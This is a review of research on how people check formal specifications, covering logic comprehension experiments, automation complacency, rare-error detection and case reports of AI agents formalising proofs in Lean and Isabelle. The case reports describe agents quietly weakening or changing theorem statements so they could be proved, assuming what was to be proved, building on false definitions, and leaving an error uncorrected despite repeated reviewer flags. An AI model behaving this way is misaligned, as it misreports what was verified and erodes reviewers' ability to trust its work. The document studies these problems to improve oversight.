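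Siu and colleagues suggest as one explanation that people looked for a winning plan and stopped when they found one. A winning plan doesn't answer the question, which was whether blue can lose. They also cite older research in which people took longer to process negative information and avoided the effort when they could.

Each set of rules was shown as a formula, an indented English text, or a decision tree. People preferred the text, but the format made no reliable difference to their accuracy, so unfamiliar symbols were probably not the main obstacle. An AI that explains its specification in plain English spares the reviewer from learning the notation, but the reviewer still has to work out what the rules allow.

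People who knew more about formal methods scored slightly higher (the correlation was 0.28), but scores varied widely among the 13 who knew the field well. These 13 were very confident, and no less so when they were wrong. The others were only slightly more confident when they were right, so a team could not have used either group's confidence to decide which verdicts to check again.

The task was new to everyone, and experts in formal methods rarely do such checks by hand. They would use a tool, which could have answered every question here. The researchers needed questions with a definite answer, so they used winning the game as a stand-in for what the user wants. In real validation, nobody has stated the goal so exactly, which probably makes the task harder. But a real reviewer usually knows the system and can run it, whereas participants could not run it.

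### Working through examples

A follow-up by Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), also called *STL*, tested whether people judge rules better if they have to work through examples first. In their game, a blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a red player. The rules used the words "always" and "eventually" in place of symbols. Each participant judged ten sets of rules, answering only whether or not each set guaranteed a win.

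One group only gave answers. The other two groups first had to draw routes for the player on the grid. They had to draw three winning routes that obeyed the rules before answering that the rules guaranteed a win, or one losing route that obeyed the rules before answering that a win was not guaranteed. In one of these two groups, software rejected any route that broke the rules.

| | Accuracy | Average time | People who gave up |
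|---|---|---|---|
| Answered only | 62% | 20 min | 4 of 17 |
| Drew routes, no feedback | 66% | 36 min | 3 of 18 |
| Drew routes, with feedback | 67% | 40 min | 1 of 16 |

All three groups did better than the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Drawing routes about doubled the time people took but did not reliably improve their accuracy. But the experiment could have missed a moderate benefit, because Hurley and colleagues left out the people who gave up, and each group had only 13 to 15 members. A comparison of that size is likely to detect only gains of about 16 points or more. Leaving those people out may also have made the group that only answered look more accurate than it was, since it lost the most members.

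The routes people drew suggest why the exercise helped so little. When the rules guaranteed a win, people who answered correctly were more likely to have drawn routes that obeyed the rules. But when the rules allowed a loss, people who answered wrongly were more likely to have drawn such routes, presumably because they found some that won and concluded that all of them would. Some people who correctly rejected the rules based their answer on a losing route that the rules did not permit.

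A single legal route that loses is enough to prove that the rules are bad, but three that win are only weak evidence that the rules are good. The exercise therefore had people who were inclined to approve the rules spend their time collecting weak evidence. One participant instead looked for a losing route by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught, much as a model checker searches for a counterexample. Hurley and colleagues suggest training people to look for losing routes, or having software find them and show them to the reviewer.

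The affirmation bias did not reappear in the follow-up, where the validity of the rules had no reliable effect on accuracy. The follow-up also differed from the first experiment in its game, its wording and the number of possible answers. Siu and colleagues had found a similar bias when they reanalysed an earlier study of temporal logic, in which people had more trouble recognising that a sequence of events broke a formula than that it satisfied one. The evidence that people judge such rules poorly is therefore stronger than the evidence that they lean towards approving them.

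*Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) proposes a method in which the user never has to read a formula. The software starts with a large set of candidate formulas, sometimes millions, and shows the user examples of how the system might behave. The user labels each example as acceptable or not, and each label eliminates the candidates that conflict with it. For the lock, an example might show process 1 entering twice in a row while process 2 stays away. Accepting this example eliminates every candidate that forces the processes to alternate. The method relies on the engineer understanding the system correctly. An engineer who believes that both processes always want the file might reject the example, and the resulting formula would then reflect that misconception.

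### Misreadings of temporal logic

To judge a whole set of rules, a reviewer must understand each formula and work out what the formulas imply together. Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) studied how people understand single formulas. They began the project after two of them heard a talk on using temporal logic to plan robots' movements. The speaker made a mistake when introducing the logic, and neither the speaker nor the audience, which had some knowledge of the subject, noticed it.

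The researchers used linear temporal logic, which has G and F but no measured quantities or time limits. It also has X, for "in the next state", and U, for "until". After a first round to develop the questions, they tested 57 students on a logic course, 29 researchers who had used the logic before, and 11 students from a later year of the course. People translated short formulas into English and English sentences into formulas. Most of the questions were about a panel with red, green and blue lights. The share of wrong answers was:

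| | Students, 2021 | Researchers, 2021 | Students, 2022 |
|---|---|---|---|
| English into logic | 47% | 28% | 47% |
| Logic into English | 23% | 15% | 24% |

In every group, people made about twice as many errors writing formulas as reading them. This seems to favour having an AI write the formulas and a person read them, at least if the AI makes fewer errors than the person would.

The true difference may be smaller, however, mainly because an English answer can be vague, whereas a formula either matches the correct one or does not. Someone who translates "Red U Green" as "Red is on until Green is on" has not shown whether they know what U means. Some of the English sentences were also ambiguous, but this explains little of the difference. The researchers attributed 18 of the first student group's wrong formulas to a reasonable reading that they had not intended, and the error rate would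 still be above 40 per cent without those answers.

In this logic, "*x* until *y*" requires that *y* eventually happens. About half of the first student group and nine of the 11 later students wrongly thought that the formula could also hold if *x* continued forever. Two of the researchers made the same mistake. A reader with this misconception would not realise that "process 2 waits until process 1 leaves", in a specification for the lock, requires process 1 to leave at some point.

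The researchers made a mistake with this operator themselves. They describe "G(Red) U (not Red)", which students often wrote, as impossible to satisfy, but any sequence that starts with the red light off satisfies it, because the condition after "until" is already met.

The most common error in writing formulas was leaving out a G. Without one, a formula such as "not both inside" applies only to the first state. In the lock model, both processes start outside, so the model checker would confirm this formula even if both could enter later. People also read formulas as if a missing G were there. A reviewer could therefore read the AI's formula as "the two processes are never inside together", see that the checker has confirmed it, and approve a misformalisation.

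Another formula meant that whenever the red light is on, it is off in the next state and on again in the one after. Eight people described this as a red light that blinks forever, but a light that never comes on also satisfies the formula. Greenman and colleagues see a kind of confirmation bias in these answers, and suggest that people might have avoided the error if they had also been asked for one sequence that satisfies the formula and one that does not. A reviewer can write two such sequences for any short formula. This differs from the exercise in Hurley and colleagues' experiment because the reviewer has to find a sequence that violates the formula every time, even when the formula seems right.

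Most people could translate a short formula into acceptable English, but participants in Siu and colleagues' experiment did badly even when the rules were already in English. The tests and participants differed in many ways, but the contrast suggests that working out what the rules allow in combination is the harder part of review.

### Studies of the language Z

In *Seven lesser known myths of formal methods* (1996), Vinter, Loomes and Kornbrot began a project to test whether formal notation protects people from the errors they make when they reason in ordinary language. Their later report, *Applying Software Metrics to Formal Specifications*, covers experiments with 120 people who knew Z, an older specification language based on logic and set theory. The participants included academic staff, students and software professionals, and had used Z for more than four years on average.

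One question concerned a nuclear reactor whose specification said that if the cooler's temperature is above the maximum, the reported status is not "OK". People were told that the status was not "OK" and asked what followed about the temperature. Nothing follows, because the status might not be "OK" for another reason. In some questions of this form, up to 45 per cent of people drew a conclusion that did not follow. Over all the questions about if-then rules, people were right 90 per cent of the time when the specification described a realistic system and 79 per cent when it described coloured shapes. On many tasks in the other experiments, however, people did better with abstract material.

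People who had used Z for longer tended to answer the if-then questions more accurately (a correlation of 0.41). But participants also tended to make the same errors as each other. In a pilot study, every participant made the same mistake when translating a simple piece of Z into English. Vinter and colleagues warn that a team may overlook such errors in peer review. Adding a second reviewer helps less if both are likely to misread the same line, a problem similar to the faults that separate programmers shared in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

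*Formal Specification Comprehension* (Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer, 2014) reports a test of 25 students near the end of a course on Z. The students answered 89 per cent of the questions about mathematical symbols correctly. They got 83 per cent right when a question involved a single if-then rule and 66 per cent when one such rule was inside another. They did worst, at 63 per cent, on operations whose conditions left some situations uncovered. The test was small and covered only one class, but it suggests that even readers who know the notation well have trouble noticing what a specification leaves out.

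### What reading and proving each catch

A reviewer can also look for errors in a specification by trying to prove things about it. *AUXSPEC* (Wang, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) compared this with reading the specification. The researchers had AI models write Lean specifications for LeetCode programming puzzles and examined 300 of them closely.

Each specification defines the valid inputs and describes the correct output twice. One version states what makes an output correct, without regard to how a computer would check it. The other is a test that Lean can run on any proposed output. A theorem states that the two versions agree on every valid input. The 300 specifications had already passed a set of test cases and review by AI judges, so any remaining errors were ones these checks had missed.

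One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared every part of the 300 files with the puzzle descriptions, without help from an AI. The reviewer recorded an error only after finding a test case that exposed it and writing a correction that worked. Separately, the team tried to prove the theorem for every puzzle. Reading and proving together revealed 14 specifications with errors:

| How the error came to light | Specifications |
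|---|---|
| Reading only | 9 |
| Both reading and a proof attempt | 3 |
| A proof attempt only | 2 |

The team had already proved the theorem in all nine cases where only reading revealed the error. Suppose a puzzle asks for the second-largest different number in a list, so that the answer for 5, 5, 3 is 3. If the AI overlooks the word "different", both versions of its specification will give 5. A proof of the theorem shows that the two versions agree, but not that they match the puzzle description. To find the error, someone has to compare the specification with the description.

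The two errors that only proof attempts revealed came from how Lean interprets a formula. One specification contained a condition of the form "for every *i*, *i* < *n* → A ↔ B", where the arrows mean "implies" and "exactly when". It reads naturally as "for every *i* below *n*, A holds exactly when B does", but Lean groups the symbols as "for every *i*, (*i* < *n* → A) ↔ B". When *i* is not below *n*, the part in brackets is automatically true, so B must be true too. The specification therefore rejected every possible output. The reviewer had read the condition as its author presumably intended it and seen nothing wrong, but a proof has to use Lean's interpretation.

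The other specification compared distances using floating-point numbers, the rounded decimals that computers use for speed. Lean's logic does not expose how operations on these numbers work, so nobody could prove or refute the theorem.

Reading found 12 of the 14 known errors, but this overstates the reviewer's hit rate because nobody can count the errors that both methods missed. The proof attempts offer a fairer test, since they found errors without the reviewer's help. They exposed five faulty specifications, of which the reviewer had caught three. Five is far too few for a reliable estimate, and those errors may be unusually hard to see. The researchers did not report how many suspicions were unfounded, so the false alarm rate is unknown.

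The team also trained two AI models to write specifications, and had two people review 100 of the outputs that had passed the automatic checks, without knowing which model had written each one. They found errors in ten. In each of these, the specification left out a restriction on the input that was in the puzzle description, such as a range of permitted values. Both reviewers examined 20 of the outputs and agreed on every one, including two with errors. Their agreement is encouraging, but both may have missed the same errors.

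These reviewers found omissions, which Bollin and Rauner-Reithmayer's students had difficulty spotting. The reviewers had the restrictions in writing and a set of questions for checking each part of the specification. They could therefore look for a formal counterpart to every sentence in the restrictions, but this doesn't work for a requirement that nobody has written down.

### Proofs written in prose

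Mathematicians still write and review many proofs in ordinary prose, where no proof assistant checks the steps. Inglis and Alcock (2012), in *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, recorded the eye movements of research mathematicians and first-year students as they judged whether short proofs were valid. The students spent more of their time on surface features such as the formulas. The mathematicians moved back and forth between neighbouring lines more than the students did, apparently to work out why one line followed from the other. Reading this way should help reviewers find errors like the one in the lock model.

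Even so, the mathematicians did not always agree about which proofs were valid. Inglis and colleagues (2013) then asked 109 research mathematicians to judge a single proof in elementary calculus, and they were also divided. Most of those who accepted the proof still accepted it after seeing an objection raised by other mathematicians. Some of the disagreement probably reflects different standards for how much a proof may leave unsaid, so it doesn't show that half of a group missed a flaw. But it does mean that a reviewer's approval of a written proof depends partly on who the reviewer is.

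Training can improve how students read proofs. In *Self-Explanation Training Improves Proof Comprehension*, Hodds, Alcock and Inglis (2014) gave students a short booklet that taught them to explain to themselves how each line of a proof related to earlier lines and to what they already knew. Students who studied the booklet gave better explanations and scored higher on a comprehension test than those who did not. Their eye movements also suggested that they read with more effort. The tests measured how well students understood correct proofs, not whether the training helped them find errors in faulty ones.

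A team could easily try the method on specifications. For the lock, a reviewer would have to explain how each rule connects with the others, and would be unable to explain how *turn* ever stops being 0. However, Hurley and colleagues' experiment is a reason for caution, because their participants also did extra work on each set of rules and gained little from it.

### Writers and reviewers of the same model

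None of these experiments compared how many errors were found by people who wrote a formal specification and by people who only reviewed it. The closest is *Human agency in initial human-AI proof formalization workflows* (Collins, Frieder and colleagues, 2026), which compared writing with and without AI. Seven people, most of them researchers but not expert mathematicians, each translated six mathematical statements and their proofs into Lean, three without AI and three with any tools they liked.

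With AI, the chance that both the statement and the proof were correct rose by 30 percentage points, with a plausible range of 10 to 50. AI did not reliably change how long people took. Five of the seven people did most of the writing themselves and used AI for small completions or to find existing results. One person, who had little experience of Lean or mathematics, handed over nearly everything and got only one of the six problems right. The tools predated the agents that can now write an entire formal proof. Collins and colleagues did not test what people understood about the finished work or whether they could find errors in it.

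Even a clear finding that writers catch more errors than reviewers would not settle who should write, because the number of errors that remain also depends on how many there were at the start:

errors left = errors in the draft × share that the reviewer misses

The researchers who took part in Greenman and colleagues' study got 28 per cent of their formulas wrong. Of the 300 AI-written specifications that Wang and colleagues examined, about 5 per cent had known errors before anyone reviewed them. If both figures held for the same task, a person writing their own formulas would have to find more than 80 per cent of their errors just to match an AI's unreviewed work. The two tasks were very different, though, and the AI's specifications had already passed automatic tests, which the participants did not have. The remaining errors may also differ in kind. People writing temporal logic often left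 out an operator, which a good test can expose, while a proof had failed to reveal most of the errors in the AI's specifications.

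## Experiments on people supervising automation that is usually right

The better an AI's drafts are, the more correct work a reviewer has to read for each error. Pilots and industrial plant operators have been in a similar position for decades, because machines do most of the work while people watch for failures. Research on these jobs is relevant to the worry that even a knowledgeable reviewer will look less carefully at work that is usually right.

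### What automation leaves to people

Engineers often automate a task because they consider people unreliable at it. Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, pointed out that engineers still leave people the parts they can't work out how to automate. Usually this means monitoring the machine and taking over when it fails. Bainbridge argued that automation makes this remaining work harder and also takes away the practice that prepares people for it.

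Someone who runs a chemical plant by hand uses their knowledge of it all day and soon finds out when they are wrong. After only watching for a long time, the same person is in effect inexperienced, yet they have to take over when the plant is behaving strangely and needs more skill than usual. Bainbridge reported a concern that automated plants were relying on the skills of former manual operators, which later generations would not have. Formal work may now be in a similar position, since many reviewers of AI-written models learned by writing their own.

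Operators also need to know what the plant is doing at the moment. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might arrive 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for it. An operator who has to take over suddenly hasn't had that time.

According to Bainbridge, vigilance experiments show that even a highly motivated person can't stay attentive to a display on which little happens for more than about half an hour. An alarm can monitor the display instead, but then someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. Making operators keep a log doesn't guarantee their attention either, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A compulsory review checklist could fail in the same way.

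Bainbridge's most serious objection was that people supervising a computer's decisions have "an impossible task". A computer can weigh more factors than a person, and faster, so nobody can check in real time that it is following its rules. People can only judge whether its decisions seem acceptable, and it is unclear what they could base that judgement on if engineers installed the computer because human judgement was not good enough.

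Formal methods avoid part of this difficulty because a proof assistant checks that the rules are followed. The reviewer still has to judge whether the specification is acceptable, but engineers usually delegate the writing because it takes a long time, not because they can't say what they want.

Bainbridge suggested that operators control the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. If people must monitor a computer's decisions in detail, the computer should make them by a method and at a speed that people can follow, even when a faster method exists. The systems that fail least often may need the most spending on training, because their operators get the least practice. Bainbridge based these arguments on reasoning, industrial examples and earlier studies. Later researchers tested some of the arguments in experiments.

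### Complacency and automation bias

Automation complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants. *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'* (Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh, 1993) provided the first experimental evidence of its effects. In four half-hour sessions, 40 participants flew a simulated aircraft on a personal computer, steering and managing the fuel by hand while an automatic system looked for malfunctions. Participants were supposed to notice any malfunctions the system missed. The share the system caught stayed constant, either low or high, for some participants and switched between low and high every ten minutes for others.

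After about 20 minutes, people whose automation had constant reliability were substantially worse at detecting its failures than people whose automation varied in reliability. But when monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, however reliable the automation was. So participants could monitor the automation, and did it badly only when other work competed for their attention. This weakens the argument that delegating the writing frees people to review, if engineers use the freed time to start the next feature while they review the last one, because they then recreate the conditions in which people missed failures.

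Automation bias means following an automated recommendation instead of searching and judging for oneself. A person may overlook a problem because the machine gave no warning, as when an engineer sees that the model checker has confirmed the lock model and doesn't ask whether either process can ever enter. A person may also act on wrong advice, for example by deleting a necessary requirement because the AI's output labels it redundant.

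Researchers had usually studied complacency and automation bias separately. The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010) explained both in terms of attention. It concluded that both affect experts as well as novices, that simple practice does not overcome complacency, and that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias. If the same is true of formal work, telling reviewers to be careful will achieve little. Giving them time to review without other tasks looks more promising, because Parasuraman and colleagues' participants did well when they had no other task.

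### When checking less is reasonable

People should check a reliable system less than an unreliable one, since checking takes time they could spend on something else. A missed error therefore doesn't prove complacency. Whether a check is worthwhile depends on four quantities:

chance of an error × share of errors that the check finds × cost of an error that gets through > cost of the check

Suppose a review takes ten minutes and finds 60 per cent of errors, and each error that gets through adds 20 hours of work later. If one model in 20 contains an error, a review saves 36 minutes of later work on average, so it is well worth doing. If one model in 100 contains an error, it saves about seven minutes, which is less than the ten minutes it takes. Whether a reviewer who skips the check is complacent or sensible therefore depends on the error rate. For a safety-critical system, an error could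 do so much harm that checking would be worthwhile even if only one model in 10,000 had one.

To tell complacency from a sensible saving of effort, researchers need to compare how much people check with how much they should, which depends on how often the system is wrong and how serious its errors are. Parasuraman and colleagues' experiment partly does this. The varying automation switched between low and high reliability, so its average reliability was probably about the same as that of the two constant kinds combined, and is unlikely to explain why people with constant automation missed more errors. But the comparison alone can't establish that these people checked too little, because the others may have checked more than was worthwhile.

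Whether a check is worth doing also depends on whose interests count. A reviewer who loses ten minutes by checking, and will be on another project when the error surfaces, may have good reason to skip a check that their employer would want done. This is a problem of incentives, so treating it as a lapse of attention would not solve it.

### Out of the loop

The out-of-the-loop problem is the difficulty people have in noticing and handling a failure after a machine has been doing the task. In a 1995 experiment, researchers automated a navigation task with an expert system, a program that gives advice based on rules from specialists. When the system failed, people took longer to make decisions, and this delay was associated with a poorer understanding of the situation. The researchers thought this was most likely because people had processed the information passively while the system was working.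 People's understanding depended heavily on how much control they kept. This resembles the generation effect, in which people remember information better when they produce it themselves.

*Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) reports a later experiment on which parts of a task people need to keep. Thirty people did a complex control task in which the computer could monitor the displays, generate options, choose among them or carry them out. Having the computer carry out the options helped people most while the automation worked. But when it failed, people who had not been carrying out the task themselves recovered less well. Having the computer choose among the options reduced people's workload and was associated with a better grasp of the situation, but improved performance only slightly.

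These results raise doubts about having the engineer make the design decisions and the AI write them down, which is a natural way to divide formal work. That arrangement automates the carrying out of decisions, and automating that step hurt recovery in the experiment. Having people and the computer generate options together also gave significantly worse results than leaving the job to either one alone, so working jointly with an AI is not necessarily a safe compromise. But the experiment measured recovery in a simulation that kept running, whereas an engineer who finds an error in a model can stop and think.

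In *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft*, Endsley uses the crash of an airliner near Cali, Colombia, as an example of the problem. The crew meant to fly to a navigation point called Rozo, which their map marked with an R, so they entered R in the flight computer. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a point near Bogotá, so the plane turned left, away from Cali. The crew noticed more than a minute later that they were off course, and spent several minutes trying to work out why. They then turned back towards Cali, still descending and apparently unaware of how close the ground was.

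The flight computer did exactly what the crew had told it to do, but the instruction did not mean what they intended, much like a misformalisation. Endsley also points out that the computer displayed whatever route the crew had entered, so a wrong route looked as orderly as a right one. To find the mistake, the crew had to compare the display with a paper map, which used different names for some of the same points. Similarly, a reviewer who checks an AI's model only against the AI's own explanation has no independent source to compare it with. We can't tell from the crash how much of the delay was due to automation, though, because the crew were also under time pressure and some of the names were confusing.

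### Whether the pattern holds for skilled work

A 2014 meta-analysis combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. People usually did better with more automation while it worked (average rank correlation 0.51, on a scale from −1 to 1). In the nine experiments that also measured how well people did the task by hand after the automation failed, more automation tended to make them worse at it (−0.34). Because the analysis used only the order of the conditions in each experiment, and counted only statistically significant differences, it can indicate the direction of the effect but not its size.

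The harm after a breakdown seemed greatest when the machine went beyond analysing information to choosing what to do. Among experiments that crossed this boundary, the correlation was −0.90, but apparently only two of them had measured performance after a breakdown. The researchers suggested that choosing one's own actions works like the generation effect and keeps people aware of what is happening. This explanation doesn't fit well with the 1999 experiment, in which people had better awareness when the choice was automated.

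Jamieson and Skraaning, in *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, accept that the results may apply to simple work but doubt that they apply to complex jobs. Only four of the 18 experiments had participants who were not students. Jamieson and Skraaning compared these four with their own experiment, in which licensed nuclear plant operators worked in a full-scale simulator. While the automation was working, more of it improved performance in one of the five experiments, worsened it in another and made no clear difference in the other three. The nuclear operators understood the situation better with more automation.

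This is a fair warning against applying results from students with a few hours of training to professionals. It is much weaker evidence that professionals cope well when automation fails. Only one of the five experiments, with air traffic controllers, measured how they cope, and it found no clear effect.

Jamieson and Skraaning also doubt that automation comes in degrees. They cite a report for the US Federal Aviation Administration, which describes airlines that defined fixed levels of automation for their pilots and later abandoned those levels. Pilots combine the autopilot, the automatic throttle and other systems in many ways, which don't form a single scale. Delegation in formal work doesn't form a single scale either. One engineer may write the model and have the AI write the properties, while another does the reverse, and it makes little sense to ask which has delegated more. A study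 of delegation would do better to record who wrote which part.

### Why people miss rare errors

People can miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare, even if they are trying hard and no machine is involved. In visual search, where people look for a target in an image, psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect. In an early experiment described in *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*, people missed 7 per cent of targets when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only one in a hundred did.

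*The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. When targets were rare, people became much more reluctant to report one, by about 1.8 standard deviations, but not reliably worse at telling targets from other things. The true increase in reluctance may be smaller, since small studies found larger effects, and more than half of the eligible comparisons lacked the necessary data.

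To see what such a shift does, imagine a reviewer who checks 1,000 formal statements. The hit rates below match the early experiment. The false alarm rates are invented, but they are consistent with a reviewer whose ability to tell good statements from bad ones stays the same:

| | Statements with errors | Hit rate | False alarm rate | Errors missed | Sound statements marked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
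| Errors common | 500 | 93% | 10% | 35 | 50 |
| Errors rare, reviewer unchanged | 10 | 93% | 10% | 0.7 | 99 |
| Errors rare, reviewer more reluctant | 10 | 70% | 1.3% | 3 | 13 |

By becoming more reluctant to report errors, the reviewer avoids 86 false alarms but misses 2.3 more errors on average. This is worthwhile only if a missed error does less harm than about 37 false alarms. In a reactor's control software, it would surely do more. But the reviewer may not have weighed this, and may simply have got used to answering that nothing is wrong.

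According to a leading theory of the effect, when targets are rare, people demand more evidence before they call something a target and give up the search sooner. A reviewer who rarely meets errors would then be less likely to reach one and less likely to recognise it.

Expertise does not seem to protect people. Caruso and colleagues found no reliable difference between novices and professionals, and *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists and airport screeners show the effect too. Reviewers of formal work might start from a worse position, since Siu and colleagues' participants leaned towards approving formal rules even when half were bad.

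The shift was larger in experiments that told people after every image whether they were right, probably because they learned from a long run of correct "nothing there" answers how rare the targets were. Reviewers of formal models seldom learn straight away whether they were right to approve something, so the shift may be smaller for them than in many laboratory studies.

Reviewers could instead become too strict when errors are rare. When people sort items one at a time without feedback, and one category becomes rarer, they sometimes start to include borderline cases that they would previously have left out. Deciding whether a formal statement is faithful to its source is partly a judgement of this kind, so a reviewer of very good AI output might start objecting to trivial differences in wording. No experiment has tested which tendency is stronger when people review specifications.

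The effect is hard to remove. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes an earlier test of seven countermeasures, including slowing people's responses and having two people search together. Only one countermeasure raised the detection of rare targets. It inserted short bursts of images in which targets were common and gave people feedback on them, but false alarms also rose. The equivalent for formal work would be to give reviewers a short set of models with seeded errors before a real review.

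Seeding errors might also make reviewers distrust the AI and repeat its work. Bainbridge warned against making a computer fail more often to keep its operators alert, because they would stop trusting it. In one study she cites, people performed worse with a computer's help because they made all the decisions anyway and had to check the computer's as well. Telling reviewers that the planted errors are part of a practice set, and did not come from the AI, might avoid this.

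### Reviewing a document and watching a process

The limits on vigilance and the delays in taking over from a failed machine matter less in formal review than in an aircraft, which keeps moving while its crew work out what has gone wrong. A specification stays the same until someone edits it, so a reviewer can stop after half an hour, come back the next day, reread a definition, run the model checker or ask a colleague. These limits and delays matter more when someone supervises a coding agent as it works, because the files change while the person is watching.

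Rare errors are still easy to miss when the material stays in view. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes that classic vigilance experiments used signals that appeared only briefly, whereas a mammogram stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. In North America, about three or four of every 1,000 women screened have breast cancer. The low-prevalence effect also occurs in this kind of search, even though the searcher has unlimited time and decides when to stop looking.

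Competition for attention can also affect document review, because a reviewer with ten more AI-written models waiting has a reason to finish quickly, even if the current one doesn't change during the review. None of these experiments used a language model, which, unlike a warning light, can give plausible reasons for a wrong recommendation when someone questions it. Results from cockpits and control rooms may therefore understate how easily people accept bad advice from an AI.

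Because a document is static, its errors can also be harder to detect. When an autopilot follows the wrong route, the aircraft eventually leaves its course, and the crew have a chance to notice. A misformalisation in an approved specification may produce no visible change and can remain until someone builds on the specification, or until the real system does something the specification was supposed to rule out.

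## Case reports and surveys from software teams and proof projects

Researchers choose which errors to plant in seeded-error experiments. Reports from real projects show which errors AI systems make in formal work and how people noticed them, but these reports have no comparison group and can describe only the errors that somebody found.

### Errors in AI-written formalisations

In *Just Type It in Isabelle!*, Kappelmann, Schäffeler and colleagues (2026) had an AI agent work on a problem from the proof assistant Isabelle. When Isabelle prints a formula, it has to label enough parts with their types, such as "whole number" or "list", for a computer to recover the same formula from the text. It should leave out unnecessary labels, which make the formula hard to read. Isabelle's algorithm for choosing the labels had only an informal description, and a faulty shortcut in the program sometimes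 dropped a necessary label.

The agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, had to state exactly what the algorithm should achieve and prove that it does, at first in ordinary mathematical prose. A human expert independently did the same job in about five days. The AI's version cost $70 and took two hours of computing and one day of human review.

The first draft contained serious errors. For example, the agent worded the claim that no label is superfluous so that it was vacuous. From the second draft on, the agent reviewed its own work and simulated a peer review before handing the draft over. These reviews caught some logical errors, such as a misused assumption, but missed many that the human reviewer found. The agent persuaded itself and its simulated referees "fairly quickly" that the paper deserved publication, but the human reviewers considered it ready to formalise only after four rounds.

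Another agent then translated the draft into Isabelle's formal language, with proofs that Isabelle accepted. The reviewers found that the formal statements didn't match the draft. The main results concerned an abstract version of the problem and weren't connected to the algorithm's actual output. The agent corrected this when the reviewers pointed it out. However, it had also assumed one particular order for processing the labels while claiming to allow any order, and this error is still in the final version, although the reviewers raised it repeatedly. A reviewer's hit rate can therefore overstate what a review achieves, because the AI may not correct the errors the reviewer marks.

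Later work may depend on an error that nobody finds early. In *Theory-Scale Auto-Formalization of Logic for Computer Science*, Feng, Pu and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to translate a logic textbook into about 85,000 lines of Lean. One of the book's rules lets a person conclude that everything has some property after proving it for an arbitrary *y*, provided they have assumed nothing about *y*. Without this condition, someone who assumes that *y* is even could conclude that every number is even. The agent left out the condition, which came at the end of a long definition.

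The automatic checks missed the omitted condition. Later, an agent working on a theorem that relied on the rule repeatedly failed to complete the proof, and could not tell whether the proof was hard or the definition was wrong. A human expert traced the failures to the missing condition. Feng and colleagues report that agents that inherit a false definition usually work around it, so the statements they add are also unfaithful, and people eventually have to undo the definition and everything built on it.

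Agents also changed what a theorem meant in order to prove it. In *AI-Assisted Auto-formalization for Trustworthy Scientific Computing*, Tekriwal, Teranishi and colleagues (2026) gave agents written proofs about numerical algorithms to translate into Lean. When one agent could not prove a theorem about functions of several variables, it substituted the single-variable version. Another agent replaced real matrices with complex ones because Lean's mathematics library had the necessary results only for complex matrices.

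The most troublesome case was a limit on the rounding error when a computer adds a long list of numbers in pairs. The written proof assumed that no number would become too large or too small for the computer to store. The agent took this to mean that it could use a hypothetical number format with no such limits. It also assumed an inequality that it was supposed to prove, and described an arbitrary way of adding the numbers instead of the actual algorithm. The agent needed six attempts, and people corrected the statement after each of the first five.

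Tekriwal and colleagues found that the most effective remedy was for experts to specify in advance how to represent each quantity and which assumptions the agent could make. They also told the agents that admitting a gap in a proof was better than stating a misleading theorem. This advice is based on a handful of cases, some of which went well from the start. Given precise definitions and a complete written proof, GPT-6 Astra took 4 minutes and 18 seconds to formalise a rule used in generating fast numerical code, and it needed no corrections.

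### What the reviewers knew beforehand

The people who caught these errors had skills that someone who has only delegated formal work would lack. Kappelmann's team were specialists in proof assistants and programming languages, and had already repaired the faulty shortcut in Isabelle. Feng's reviewers all had graduate training in logic and programming languages, had used Lean before, and could compare the AI's definitions with the textbook. Even so, they spent about six person-months, dealt with more than 600 issues, and rewrote roughly 30 per cent of the major definitions, assumptions and theorems themselves.

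Tekriwal and colleagues could compare the AI's versions with the written proofs. For the matrix results, two of them had also published a formalisation in another proof assistant, Rocq, in 2024. They knew from that work how to state the theorem for real matrices, so this case is weak evidence of how a reviewer without such experience would have done.

Reviewers in these projects may be relying on skills they gained by doing the work themselves, as operators did in the automated plants Bainbridge described. The reports can't show whether a later generation of reviewers without that experience would catch the same errors.

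The Isabelle project also gives some reason for optimism. Kappelmann and colleagues report that the person supervising the agent learned the correct specification by reading and criticising its drafts. The expert who wrote the independent human version had not stated that the algorithm leaves no superfluous labels, because this seemed trivially true. The AI's draft showed that this property needed a proof. Authors seldom discover such misconceptions by rereading their own work. The evidence is only the researchers' own account of what they learned, but it suggests that an expert can understand a problem better by reading an AI's draft critically than by working alone.

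### Errors that human readers had missed

Delegating the writing to AI can also expose errors that generations of human readers missed. The classification of finite simple groups lists the basic building blocks of all finite groups. A group is a collection of symmetries, such as the 24 rotations of a cube. About 100 mathematicians proved that the list is complete, in more than 500 articles totalling some 15,000 pages. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes how staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of AI agents that produced a complete Lean proof in 24 days.

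Most of the errors found in the published arguments were minor, such as misprints, mistakes in tables and missing assumptions. But in 34 places the team had to resolve a more noteworthy problem. The most substantial concerned the Unbalanced Group Theorem, a key step in the classification. Cook (2026) explains in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its published proof was wrong. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues proved what they needed another way.

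Readers can skim a familiar-looking argument in a 15,000-page proof, but Lean has to check every step. The total number of errors found can therefore rise even if each person involved understands less of the proof than its original authors did. Lean helps more with errors in the proof than with errors in the definitions.

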